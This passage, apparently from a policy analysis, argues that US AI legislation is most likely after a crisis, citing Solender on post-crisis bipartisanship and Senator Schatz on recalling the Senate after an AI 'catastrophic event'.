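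Either effect is probably small compared with that of a crisis. Solender observes that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines after a crisis, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack. Schatz said in September that the Senate should return from its recess if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election. A law written in those circumstances would probably use whatever text and testing staff already existed, so supporters have a reason to keep working on both even when legislation can't pass.
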